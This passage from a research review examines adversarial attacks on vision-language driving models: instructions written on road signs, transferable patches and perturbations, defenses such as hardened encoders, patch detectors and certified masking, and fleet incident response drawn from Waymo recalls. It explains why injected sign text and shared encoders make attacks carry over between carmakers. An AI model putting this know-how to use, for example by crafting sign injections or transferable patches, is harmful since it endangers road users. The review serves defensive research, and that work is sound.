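The instructions' success rate also varied by language. English worked best on all six models in that comparison. GPT-4o was almost as vulnerable in Chinese, French and Spanish (87–88%) as in English (95%), but the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo was 98% in English and only 19–24% in the other three. Burbano and colleagues show individual cases in which signs in Chinese, Spanish, and a mix of Spanish and English made GPT-4o recommend a left turn, but they give no success rates by language.

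### Why words might carry over better than pixels

According to Gupta and colleagues, jailbreak images fail to transfer between models because the models' internal features don't match. Words written in the scene avoid this problem. Two encoders can represent the word "stop" by different lists of numbers, and both models can still recognize it as long as each language model has learned to connect its own encoder's list with the word. A private encoder should therefore offer little protection, and one sign could mislead two carmakers' cars even if they don't share a backbone.

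But reading is only the first of two steps. The chance that an instruction succeeds on a given model is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{read})$$

A model that reads 90% of signs and follows 10% of those it reads will be misled by 9% of the signs. Models that read well read a similar share of signs, but they may differ in how often they follow what they read.

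Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested separately whether seven VLMs detected text added to images and whether they followed it. Most detected more than 80% of the text, but following it was much rarer. When a user asked for one edit to a picture and the picture contained an instruction to make a different one, GPT-4o followed the text 8% of the time. More elaborate wording raised this to 29% at most, and Qwen2.5-VL followed the text less than 6% of the time with every wording.

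In the same study, pixel perturbations designed on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 85–94% of the time on that model, but at most 14% of the time on InternVL3 and about 1% on GPT-4o. Text therefore worked better than perturbations on GPT-4o but far worse on Qwen2.5-VL. This comparison somewhat favors text because the researchers optimized the perturbations to produce an exact plan, and attacks with such narrow goals tend to transfer poorly.

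There is also direct evidence that the meaning of the words matters. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) compared instructions with random text of the same length and appearance, in a task where VLMs judge whether an image is AI-generated. Instructions caused more errors, so their effect didn't come only from covering part of the image. Random text also caused some errors, which is a reason to include it as a control in driving tests.

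### Are better readers easier to fool?

The most capable models are the hardest to fool with misleading labels. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object stood next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word or phrase, such as "pedestrian" or "no left turn". For comparison, they used the same photographs with the writing covered up and the note left in place. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the text on the note.

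The written words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type image-text encoders. Among the large VLMs, GPT-4o lost about 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8, while some smaller ones lost more than 40.

Four versions of LLaVA in this test had the same CLIP encoder, so they show how much a shared encoder determines.

| Model | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
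|---|---|---|
| The CLIP encoder alone | 99% | 34% |
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 98% | 40% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 98% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 99% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99% | 85% |

All four inherited some of the weakness, but the largest avoided most of the errors that its encoder made alone. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models make a VLM less vulnerable and better at understanding text. The encoder's training also matters, since ten encoders with the same architecture but different training data scored between 68% and 92% on the photographs with words. A carmaker could therefore reduce its exposure to misleading labels through its choice of encoder and language model.

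Instructions, by contrast, may work better on models that are better at reading text. Burbano and colleagues found a stronger effect on GPT-4o than on InternVL, which they attribute to GPT-4o's better reading. Ling and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted their instructions because it was worse at interpreting text in images. GPT-4o was the least affected of the large VLMs by labels on sticky notes, but among the most affected by commands on signs.

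The tasks probably explain this. A model asked to identify an object has good reason to disregard a note beside it, but a model choosing a maneuver should take signs into account, since drivers must obey many of them. A model that reads text better will find more signs, and whether it follows the wrong ones depends on its training.

Models that read text better aren't always more likely to follow it, though. In tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-5 read text well but hardly ever acted on it. It also ignored helpful warnings, which in a vehicle would mean driving past a "Road Closed" sign.

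Training on driving data might help a model tell the difference. Human drivers in the recordings ignored thousands of billboards, shop signs and bumper stickers, and a model trained to imitate those drivers could learn to do the same. The model may still have seen too few fake instructions to handle them well. Burbano and colleagues doubt that task-specific training alone removes this kind of weakness, but they left the question to future work.

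### Can a vehicle ignore the text?

A sign that tells cars to drive through a crosswalk is easier to notice than a faint perturbation. People nearby can read it, recognize that it makes no sense and report it. Developers can also detect and remove text in the camera image, or design the vehicle so that written words never determine a maneuver.

Words written in the scene are visible to people, which is a disadvantage for the attacker, but people don't always read them as a model does. Some passersby won't understand a sign in another language. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) found that when two legible texts overlap, people can read both but VLMs read only one, so a person and a car may get different messages from the same sign.

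Ling and colleagues tested two kinds of defense, one that tells the model to ignore text in the scene and one that masks text before the model receives the image. Each had a strict version that applied to all text and a looser one that applied only to suspicious or irrelevant text. Masking all text gave the best protection, but it also removed useful signs. The looser versions kept more of those signs but stopped fewer attacks, partly because the attackers' instructions didn't need to contain obviously malicious words.

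Chang and colleagues measured this drawback in their image-editing task, where helpful text included copyright notices. They also tested a more selective defense that calls the VLM three times, first to list all the text in the image, then to judge whether each instruction is legitimate, and finally to make the plan. The table shows how often GPT-4o followed plainly worded text.

| Defense | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
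|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 56% |
| Remove every instruction found in the image | 0% | 0% |
| Judge each instruction first | 1% | 99% |

With more elaborate wording, the judging step still kept the success rate of misleading text below 6%, and GPT-4o followed helpful text at least 80% of the time. In one edited street scene, a billboard read "TURN RIGHT", and the unprotected model turned right while the protected one continued straight ahead as its user had asked. In another, the unprotected model drove past a "Road Closed" sign and the protected one stopped. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the defense would work in traffic.

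The judging step also takes time. Three calls in a row, at Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds each, would take 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 2.5 meters. Chang and colleagues suggest training smaller models for the first two steps. A harder problem is that the judge is a language model too, so once the first call has copied a sign's words into text, those words can work as an injection against the judge.

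Other defenses act earlier, inside the vision encoder. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes written instructions. Telling it to ignore text made it more robust to misleading labels, but a car would need to turn that instruction off whenever it had to read a sign.

Burbano and colleagues argue that a vehicle can't ignore all instructions from its surroundings. Checking who wrote a sign works only if the vehicle knows everyone entitled to give it instructions, which is impossible on a public street. Road workers hold up handwritten or temporary signs, and self-driving cars already have trouble with people who direct traffic.

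A developer could still limit how text in the scene affects a car's driving. If written words could make a car slow down or stop but never override a detected pedestrian or a red light, a sign that read "proceed" would lose most of its danger. A forged "Road Closed" sign could still stop cars of every make, along with many human drivers.

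## What can model and vehicle design do against reused attacks?

Developers can harden a public vision encoder against small perturbations and then use it in existing VLMs, so one fix protects many models. This is the best-tested defense, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and its main tests did not include patches. Patch-detection methods have so far recovered only part of the performance lost to patch attacks. Other sensors and a separate collision-avoidance system could catch some of the remaining errors, but there is little direct evidence of how well they work when an attack fools a driving VLM.

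All these results depend on what the attacker knows. Testing a defense with attacks designed before it existed shows only whether those attacks still work. An attacker who knows about the defense would include it in the surrogate model and search for a pattern that fools the model despite the defense.

### Hardening the shared encoder

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's encoder so that an attacked image produces nearly the same features as the clean image did in the original encoder. Their objective is

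$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ is the one in training, and $z$ is an altered version of the image $x_i$. The inner maximum is a feature-level attack, which they run for ten rounds of PGD. The outer minimum adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the attack's effect. The unaltered image is also within the budget, so a low value means that clean features have stayed close to the original ones too.

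A developer can therefore swap the hardened encoder into a finished VLM without retraining the projector or the language model. Hardening took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The method needs no labels or text, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) also applies it to DINO encoders.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the swap on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two VLMs with the same frozen CLIP encoder but different language models. They designed perturbations with a budget of 4/255 on one model and tried them on the other. The table gives captioning scores, where higher is better.

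| Target | Images designed on | No attack, original encoder | Attack, original encoder | Attack, encoder hardened at 2/255 | Attack, encoder hardened at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | OpenFlamingo | 115.5 | 25.5 | 115.9 | 108.8 |
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | 79.7 | 8.3 | 78.0 | 75.7 |

Because the two models shared an encoder, one attack damaged both, but one replacement encoder also protected both. Developers of separately trained networks would have to harden each one.

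The attacker in this test did not know about the replacement. Schlarmann and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on the hardened models. An informed attacker could do the same if carmakers adopted a public hardened encoder. The attacks cut LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original encoder, and from 102.4 to 40.9 with the encoder hardened at 4/255. Attempts to make LLaVA output one exact sentence succeeded in all 150 cases with the original encoder and in none with the hardened one. Hardening therefore removes much of the weakness, but every model that uses the encoder will share the weakness that remains.

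The swap may be harder in newer models. Qwen3-VL, for example, also uses features from intermediate layers of its encoder, which this objective doesn't directly preserve. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that developers who have retrained their encoder could harden it afterward with little extra compute. NVIDIA could, for instance, harden Alpamayo's encoder before carmakers distill the model, although the distilled versions might not keep the protection.

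### The cost on ordinary images

Across 13 sets of clean images, the original CLIP classified an average of 73.1% correctly, compared with 67.0% for the version hardened at 2/255 and 61.1% for the version hardened at 4/255. Hardening also made LLaVA worse at judging whether an object was present in a picture, which matters in a vehicle even without an attack.

Because attacks are rare, a car would pay this cost in almost every frame. Hardening at 4/255 lost 12 points of accuracy on clean images and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 32.4%. If all errors counted equally, it would pay off only if attackers had altered more than 27% of the images:

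$$\frac{12.0}{12.0+32.4}\approx 0.27$$

Errors caused by an attacker should count for more because the attacker chooses dangerous ones, but the calculation shows why a carmaker might still hesitate. In *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to adversarial training for driving perception, and add that such training often fails against unfamiliar attacks.

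Newer methods try to preserve more of the model's performance on clean images. *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) uses cosine similarity to compare only the direction of the clean and attacked features, instead of the distance between them. To keep the encoder from satisfying that objective by giving every image identical features, it averages two versions of the loss, each of which holds one set of features fixed. In the paper's tests on LLaVA with an attack budget of 4/255, Sim-CLIP scored 90.3 for captions and Robust CLIP scored 83.5. On clean images, Sim-CLIP scored 122.3, slightly more than the original encoder's 121.9.

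Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) did not reproduce either advantage in a later comparison, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They retrained both encoders at a higher image resolution and ran a stronger white-box attack with a budget of 8/255. The table gives LLaVA's average scores on two captioning tests and four question-answering tests.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers correct, clean | Answers correct, attacked |
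|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Robust CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial pre-training on web data | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The best encoders were trained on attacked images and their captions at web scale, not just briefly retrained on ImageNet. Web-scale training lowered accuracy on clean questions by only 2.6 points and raised it under attack by 25.9, so by the same rough calculation the gain would outweigh the loss once attackers had altered about 9% of images. It also preserved more of the ability to read text in images, which a car needs for road signs. LLaVA answered 39.0% of questions about such text correctly with the web-scale encoder, compared with 42.9% with the original CLIP, 31.0% with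 Robust CLIP and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP.

But this encoder's features don't match CLIP's, so a developer has to train the VLM around it. Later training can also undo some of the hardening. When Malik and colleagues let the encoder's weights change while adversarially training the rest of LLaVA, the captioning score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Full fine-tuning, unlike freezing, can move an ordinary public encoder away from the attacker's copy, but it might weaken a hardened one.

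The training signal also affects which objects the hardening protects. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, explain that methods guided by class names work better on the classes they trained on, while methods that preserve features, like Robust CLIP, carry over better to new classes. Their own method, which trains both kinds together and merges them, outperformed either kind alone. Carmakers want VLMs partly for rare scenes, so protection that covers only familiar objects would be much less useful to them.

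The most direct comparison for driving is in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles with Vision-Language Models* (Fime, Hossain and colleagues, 2025). It tested the original CLIP, Robust CLIP, Sim-CLIP and TeCoA, an older method guided by class names, on descriptions of driving scenes. Sim-CLIP was the most robust and kept high accuracy. Two of the paper's five authors had created Sim-CLIP, and Malik and colleagues' results on general images are a good reason for an independent group to repeat the test on driving data.

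Schlarmann, Hossain and Malik's teams all tested faint changes to the whole image, so their results provide little evidence about patches, which have no limit on how much each pixel can change. Protection also weakens when changes exceed the limit used in training. Malik and colleagues found that attacks aimed at one chosen caption largely succeeded again at 8/255 against Robust CLIP trained at 4/255. The most successful attacks on commercial VLMs used 16/255.

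### Checking the image before the model uses it

A carmaker can also leave the driving model unchanged and inspect its input. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, do this in four steps:

1. A detector reconstructs the camera image and measures the error in each block, on the assumption that attacked areas are harder to reconstruct.
2. It sorts the image into one of three groups. Small errors mean a clean image, errors concentrated in one area mean a patch, and errors spread over the frame mean a perturbation of the whole image.
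3. If it finds a patch, it paints the suspicious area gray.
4. If it finds a perturbation, it leaves the image alone and uses CLIP to check whether the image still matches the text prompt. If the match is poor, it searches for a few extra tokens to add to the prompt, which should redirect the model's attention to the driving task.

To separate patches from perturbations, the detector calculates

$$C_{\text{enh}} = C_{\text{local}}\,(1-\tilde H)^{0.8}$$

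where $C_{\text{local}}$ is the share of the total error in the largest connected suspicious area, and $\tilde H$ measures how evenly the error is spread, from 0 to 1. A patch gives a high value, because one area holds much of the error.

Peng and colleagues tested this on Dolphins with CAD, the attack that Wang and colleagues designed for driving models. Across five levels, from no attack to the strongest, NutVLM raised the model's average score from 43.7 to 44.8 out of 100 for perturbations and from 52.5 to 56.3 for patches. The paper's headline improvement of 4.89% adds these two gains together, although they come from separate tests with different scoring.

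The gain for perturbations may have little to do with removing the attack, since it was largest, at 1.8 points, on clean images. With LLaVA as the driving model, NutVLM raised the score under one attack to 50.5, compared with 43.9 for LLaVA with no attack and no defense. The extra prompt tokens seem to improve answers in general. The gain for patches is more convincing because it was only 0.5 points on clean images but between 2.8 and 6.4 on attacked ones.

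Detection is also unreliable. NutVLM's detector classified 72% of the driving images correctly. On a public set of photographs of real printed patches, it detected an attack in 86% but classified it as a patch in only 60%. In the 26% where it detected an attack but misclassified it, NutVLM would treat the patch as a perturbation and leave it visible.

The prompt search reduced the system's speed from 0.46 to 0.44 frames a second, which adds about 0.1 seconds per frame. That is small compared with the two seconds Dolphins already needed, but it would roughly double Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds. The figures exclude the detector's running time.

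CAD, which Peng and colleagues call an adaptive attack, adapts to driving models and not to NutVLM. They did not test patterns designed to be easy for the detector to reconstruct, so the results don't show how NutVLM would perform against attackers who had studied it.

Malik and colleagues tested a simpler defense, which adds random noise to each image. Noise barely changes a clean image's features, but it moves an attacked image's features back toward the clean ones. The cosine similarity between clean and attacked features rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and the scores of an ordinary LLaVA under attack rose from near zero to about those of hardened models. The defense still helped when the attacker knew about the noise and optimized each perturbation over many noisy copies, but it failed against a fully informed attacker with complete access to the system. It may also be less effective against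 patches, which attackers already design to survive changes in light and viewing angle.

### Finding a patch, and proving that it doesn't matter

A detector can look for signs of a patch in the model's internal state instead of in the image. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) trains such a detector for π0.5, a vision-language-action model for robots. When it detects a patch, the system suppresses one internal feature that tends to become active when a patch is present. The detector found the patch 82–85% of the time and raised false alarms less than 1% of the time.

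The repair worked much less well than the detection. The robot completed 54.4% of its tasks with no attack, 26.0% when the patch appeared ten times per task, and 32.4% under the same attack with the defense. When the system was told exactly when the patch was present, the robot completed only 29.2%, so a better detector alone would not solve the problem. On a smaller model, SmolVLA, the defense raised task completion by at most 1.4 points under attack and lowered it by 4.8 points without one.

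When a detector flags an attack, it might be more useful for the car to slow down or rely on other sensors than to try to repair the model's features. But at the measured false-alarm rates of 0.39% and 0.71%, a detector checking ten camera frames a second would raise a false alarm every 14 to 26 seconds, so the car couldn't brake for each one. Horiba and colleagues leave unseen attacks to future work, and they did not test an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

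Certified defenses avoid that problem by proving a result for every possible pattern up to a given size. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, developed one for robot-control models. They use a fixed set of masks that block out parts of the image, arranged so that at least one mask completely covers any patch within the limit. The system doesn't know which mask that is, so it applies them in pairs. If mask $M_{j^*}$ covers the patch, then for every other mask $M_i$

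$$M_{j^*}(M_i(x^{\Omega})) = M_{j^*}(M_i(x))$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $x^{\Omega}$ is the image with the patch. The two are identical because no pixel of the patch remains.

The system computes an action with one mask in place, then adds each of the masks in turn as a second one. It accepts the action only if it stays nearly the same every time. One of those second masks must have removed the patch, so the accepted action is close to one that the patch could not have influenced. Robot actions are continuous and never match exactly, so Lu and colleagues set the tolerance from runs without an attack. A whole run passes if its score is below the tolerance:

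$$S = \max_q\,\min_i\,\max_j\ z_{q,i,j}$$

Here $z_{q,i,j}$ is the disagreement at decision $q$ between using first mask $i$ alone and using it with second mask $j$. At every decision, at least one first mask has to agree with all its second masks.

The proof covers informed attackers, because it makes no assumption about what the patch looks like or how anyone designed it. But it has three limitations that would matter on the road:

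- **Size and number.** The patch must be a single region that stays within the limit in every frame. A poster grows in the image as the car approaches, and two posters in different places would break the assumption.
- **Computation.** With nine masks, each decision would take between 11 and 91 runs of the model. At 99 milliseconds a run, one after another, that is between 1.1 and 9 seconds.
- **Consistency without safety.** A mask could hide a distant pedestrian. If the model then chose to drive on whatever the second mask covered, the system would certify that choice. Lu and colleagues can guarantee that the robot completes its task only under the extra assumption that actions based on doubly masked images are good enough to complete it.

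Lu and colleagues tested their system on robots that handle objects, both in simulation and in the real world. In driving, the right action can depend on a small object, so the masks would have to be smaller, and more of them would be needed.

### Combining models and frames

A vehicle could run several different models and compare their answers. Fernandez and colleagues tried this with their three driving VLMs and report that it reduced the patches' success rate by 12.7 percentage points for Dolphins, 8.3 for OmniDrive and 15.2 for LeapVAD. They also report that the patches still succeeded in 58–64% of frames, but subtracting the reductions from each patch's success rate on its own model would leave 57–76%. They don't explain how they combined the models' answers.

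Even the better figure is discouraging, but the rule for combining answers matters. Suppose a patch fools each of three models in a share $p$ of frames, and the models err independently. A majority vote fails in a share

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

of frames. If $p$ is 20%, voting cuts the failures to 10%. If $p$ is 65%, about the rate for transferred patches in this study, voting raises them to 72%. A majority vote helps only if the attack fools each model less than half the time.

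A stricter rule would let the vehicle proceed only if all three models agreed that it was safe. The patch would then have to fool all of them in the same frame, which would happen 27% of the time if their errors were independent and up to 65% if they always erred together. Models that share an encoder are more likely to err together, so a second VLM built on the same backbone is a poor check on the first. The rule would also make it easier for an attacker to stop the car, because fooling any one model would be enough.

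An informed attacker would design a patch against all the models at once. Fernandez and colleagues made a patch this way that fooled each of the three models in at least 63% of frames, but they don't report how often it fooled all three in the same frame.

Comparing a model's answers over time has similar limits, because transferred patches changed most of the answers at the crosswalk. An informed attacker could also design an attack to persist across frames, as Bin Jahlan and colleagues did with video.

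### Other sensors and a separate brake

A printed poster doesn't directly alter the distances that lidar and radar measure. How much these sensors help depends on where the vehicle combines their signals with those from the cameras. If one network merges all the signals, an attacker can target that network through any of its inputs.

In *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that build a bird's-eye view of the scene. Adding lidar greatly improved detection but also gave attackers another sensor to attack. Attacks that altered both the camera and lidar signals of a network that used both almost always succeeded. Attacks designed on one such network, DAL, also seriously impaired another, BEVFusion, which has a different architecture.

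These networks are not VLMs, so combining sensors inside a single network does not guarantee safety, whether or not the network has a general backbone. But the attacker had to alter both signals, which is much harder on a street than hanging up a poster. The result therefore shows what happens when redundancy fails completely, but it does not measure how often a roadside attacker could make it fail.

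A more independent design keeps a separate collision-avoidance system that uses lidar or radar, runs its own software, and can brake regardless of what the VLM recommends. This retains some of the separation found in older vehicles. The table lists which errors such a system or a stored map could contradict, based on what each measures rather than on attack tests.

| Error in the camera model | Could lidar or radar contradict it? | Could a map? |
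|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian | Yes | No |
| Steers toward a concrete barrier | Yes | Yes, if the map includes the barrier |
| Reports an obstacle on an empty road | Yes | No |
| Reports a stop sign that isn't there | No | Yes, unless the sign could be temporary |
| Takes a red light for green | No | No, it shows only that there is a light |

A separate braking system is best suited to the errors most likely to kill someone directly, such as driving into a pedestrian or a barrier. It can't respond to a misread traffic light until another vehicle is in the way. It also can't prevent needless stops, because it can only add braking, not cancel it.

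There is little direct evidence of how well such a system would work. In Zhang and colleagues' trial with a real vehicle, only two of the seven deviations promptly triggered a warning and braking. The tests of patches on driving VLMs included no results for radar, maps or separate emergency braking. XPENG's camera-only robotaxi would have to use another camera network as a check, and a poster could also affect that network. A separately trained detector would still be a better check than a second model built on the same encoder.

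## How do operators detect an attack and limit it across a fleet?

Operators can keep their cars away from a suspicious place within hours, but they need weeks to repair the software across a fleet. In two recent recalls, Waymo took 8 and 11 weeks to go from the first known mistake to a fix on every car. Detecting an attack may be harder than either step, because a sign misread with high confidence doesn't trigger a request for help, and the mistake looks much like the ordinary ones deployed systems already make.

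### What remote staff can catch

An operator's response to an attack starts with a flag, which is any record that something may be wrong with what a car perceived. The flag can come from an onboard detector or from driving software that requests human help with an unclear scene. At Waymo, the request goes to a remote assistance agent, who answers questions but doesn't steer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these agents respond only to requests from cars and do not monitor them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

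This works when the model is uncertain but not when it is confidently wrong. If a patch leaves the model unsure whether a light is red, the car will probably send a request. If the patch instead makes the model confident that the light is green, nobody looks at the image until a complaint, traffic citation or crash prompts a review. Waymo's Critic, the model that searches driving logs for mistakes, could find the error sooner, unless it misreads the image in the same way.

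Remote assistance agents can also give the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) outlines a case in Austin, Texas, that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Michigan replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, as did five passenger vehicles. An agent might do better against an adversarial patch, because attackers optimize patches to fool neural networks rather than people.

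Outsiders can't tell how often cars request remote help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office put that question to seven US operators for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and all seven refused to answer. Every company also gave assurances that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car's software did not. About half of Waymo's agents work abroad and need only a local driver's license, which could make it harder for them to judge whether an unfamiliar American sign is genuine. Average one-way delays between car and agent ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard limits them. The delay hardly matters if the car waits for an answer, but it would matter if the car were still moving toward a light it had misread.

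### From single requests to an alarm

An operator can learn much more from a cluster of requests from the same area than from a single request. A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 tested how quickly an operator can react to such a cluster. Waymo (2026) described the events to California's regulators. The outage affected nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent before they proceed.

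Some signals had failed by noon without causing the cars much trouble. At about 5 PM, requests began to rise far above their usual number, agents fell behind, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM. Between noon and 11 PM, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

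Waymo thus took almost an hour to react to a surge whose cause was widely known. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. To detect a patch, an operator would need a broader alert that groups every kind of suspected misreading by location, including those for which no car sent a request.

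The blackout also suggests that a pattern could stop many cars at once just by making them uncertain, if their requests came faster than the agents could answer. Success rates for misreadings don't measure this danger. The cars could block traffic even while behaving cautiously, as their designers intended.

### Hours to avoid a road, weeks to repair the software

Once an operator suspects that a place is unsafe, it can change the map its cars use. Waymo did this for flooded roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it submitted to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed but kept going. The same day, Waymo used map changes and weather controls to keep its 3,791 cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still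 developing the final fix when it filed the report on May 6.

Routing cars around an adversarial patch works regardless of what is wrong with the model, so it is the natural first response. But it helps only at places the operator knows about, and the attacker can put up another copy. Removing the object protects every company's cars at that site, but the operator has to find it first and may need consent from the owner of the billboard or bus shelter. None of Waymo's recall reports involved such an object, so they are no help in estimating how long removal would take.

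Only a software change helps against copies of an attack in other places. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes a fault that resembles an attack on signs. One of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and the same thing happened five more times on April 19. Waymo began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on June 16 and finished on June 29.

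The other fault came from a software release that Waymo deployed widely in September 2025, which changed how its cars predicted the behavior of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were in its way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, from September 22. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on October 30 Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule.

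| Fault | First known event | First limit on where cars drove | Fix on all cars | Time from first event to full fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | None reported | November 17, 2025 | 56 days |
| Construction zones | April 11, 2026 | After a review that began on April 20 | June 29, 2026 | 79 days |
| Flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | Same day | Still in development on May 6, 2026 | Not known |

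Distributing the new software took 12 days for school buses and 13 for construction zones, so most of the time went into noticing the problem, finding its cause, and writing and testing the fix. Waymo could perhaps distribute an urgent fix faster, but a gradual release gives engineers a chance to stop a bad update before it reaches the whole fleet. The school-bus fault shows that an update can spread a new mistake.

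A vulnerability to an adversarial patch could take longer to fix than either fault. Engineers might have to retrain the vision encoder, distill a new student model from it and check that neither has become worse at ordinary driving. A carmaker whose encoder came from a supplier might have to wait for the supplier to retrain it.

A completed update doesn't prove that the problem is gone, either. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus fix had worked in 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents under review took place after Waymo had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Fixes for attacks face a further difficulty, because an attacker can redesign an adversarial patch to get around them.

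An operator can also suspend service while it works on a fix. The Austin school district, which had counted 19 incidents, asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. The January incident, a few weeks later, happened at 7:55 AM beside a bus that was picking up students, so Waymo's cars were on the road during pickup then.

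Suspending service could lead to more injuries if the cars are otherwise safer than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who put the company's rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians at a twelfth of the human rate. This is a weaker argument against a detour around one suspicious poster, which might delay passengers by a few minutes.

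### Attack or ordinary error?

Waymo attributes the construction-zone and school-bus faults to its own software, not to an attacker. But an attack on closure signs might look similar in an operator's logs to the six missed road closures in nine days.

Ordinary errors are common enough to hide an attack. In July 2026, the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla for about 400 km with FSD, a driver-assistance system that requires constant human supervision. FSD showed the driver the wrong speed limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones tested, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*. It also failed to show the right limit on any of six cycle streets, where bicycles have priority.

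In many of the 30 km/h zones, the car's screen showed that FSD had recognized the sign, and then displayed a limit of 50. The camera had read the sign correctly, but a later part of the software got it wrong. A log that recorded only the final speed limit would look the same if someone had altered the sign. Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, and its test lasted only three days. Tesla released its own study in September and maintains that cars using FSD do not speed excessively, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

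An Australian test found a similar weakness. Over 100 days of driving with FSD, testers had to intervene more than 90% of the time where speed limits applied only at certain hours, such as in school zones (University of Queensland, 2026). The car also weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge. An alarm triggered by repeated errors at one place would soon go off at that bridge, although nobody had tampered with anything.

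These percentages cover only difficult kinds of sign, and operators don't publish an overall error rate for their fleets. Even a low rate would produce many false leads. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. If they passed one sign per mile and misread one in 10,000, both invented figures, they would misread more than 400 signs a week without any attacker.

Engineers can test whether a suspicious object caused a mistake by replaying the recorded images with the object masked. If the model's output is then correct, the object was probably the cause. This doesn't prove intent, because an ordinary advertisement can also confuse a model. The operator will want to route its cars around the object either way, but intent matters for predicting further attacks, because an attacker who learns of the detour can choose another site.

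Researchers have fooled a commercial car with printed signs in real driving (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, 2019). The recall reports record no hostile attack of this kind on a public road, but they can't show that none has happened, because an operator would first have to recognize the attack, and a misreading that injures nobody may never appear in a public record.

### An invented example of an alarm

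Suppose someone puts up a poster that makes passing cars misread a traffic light. All the numbers in this example are invented. One misreading in ten produces a flag, and the operator's system raises an alarm after three flags at one place. If every misreading has the same independent chance $q$ of producing a flag, the average number of misreadings up to flag number $k$ is

$$E[N] = \frac{k}{q} = \frac{3}{0.1} = 30$$

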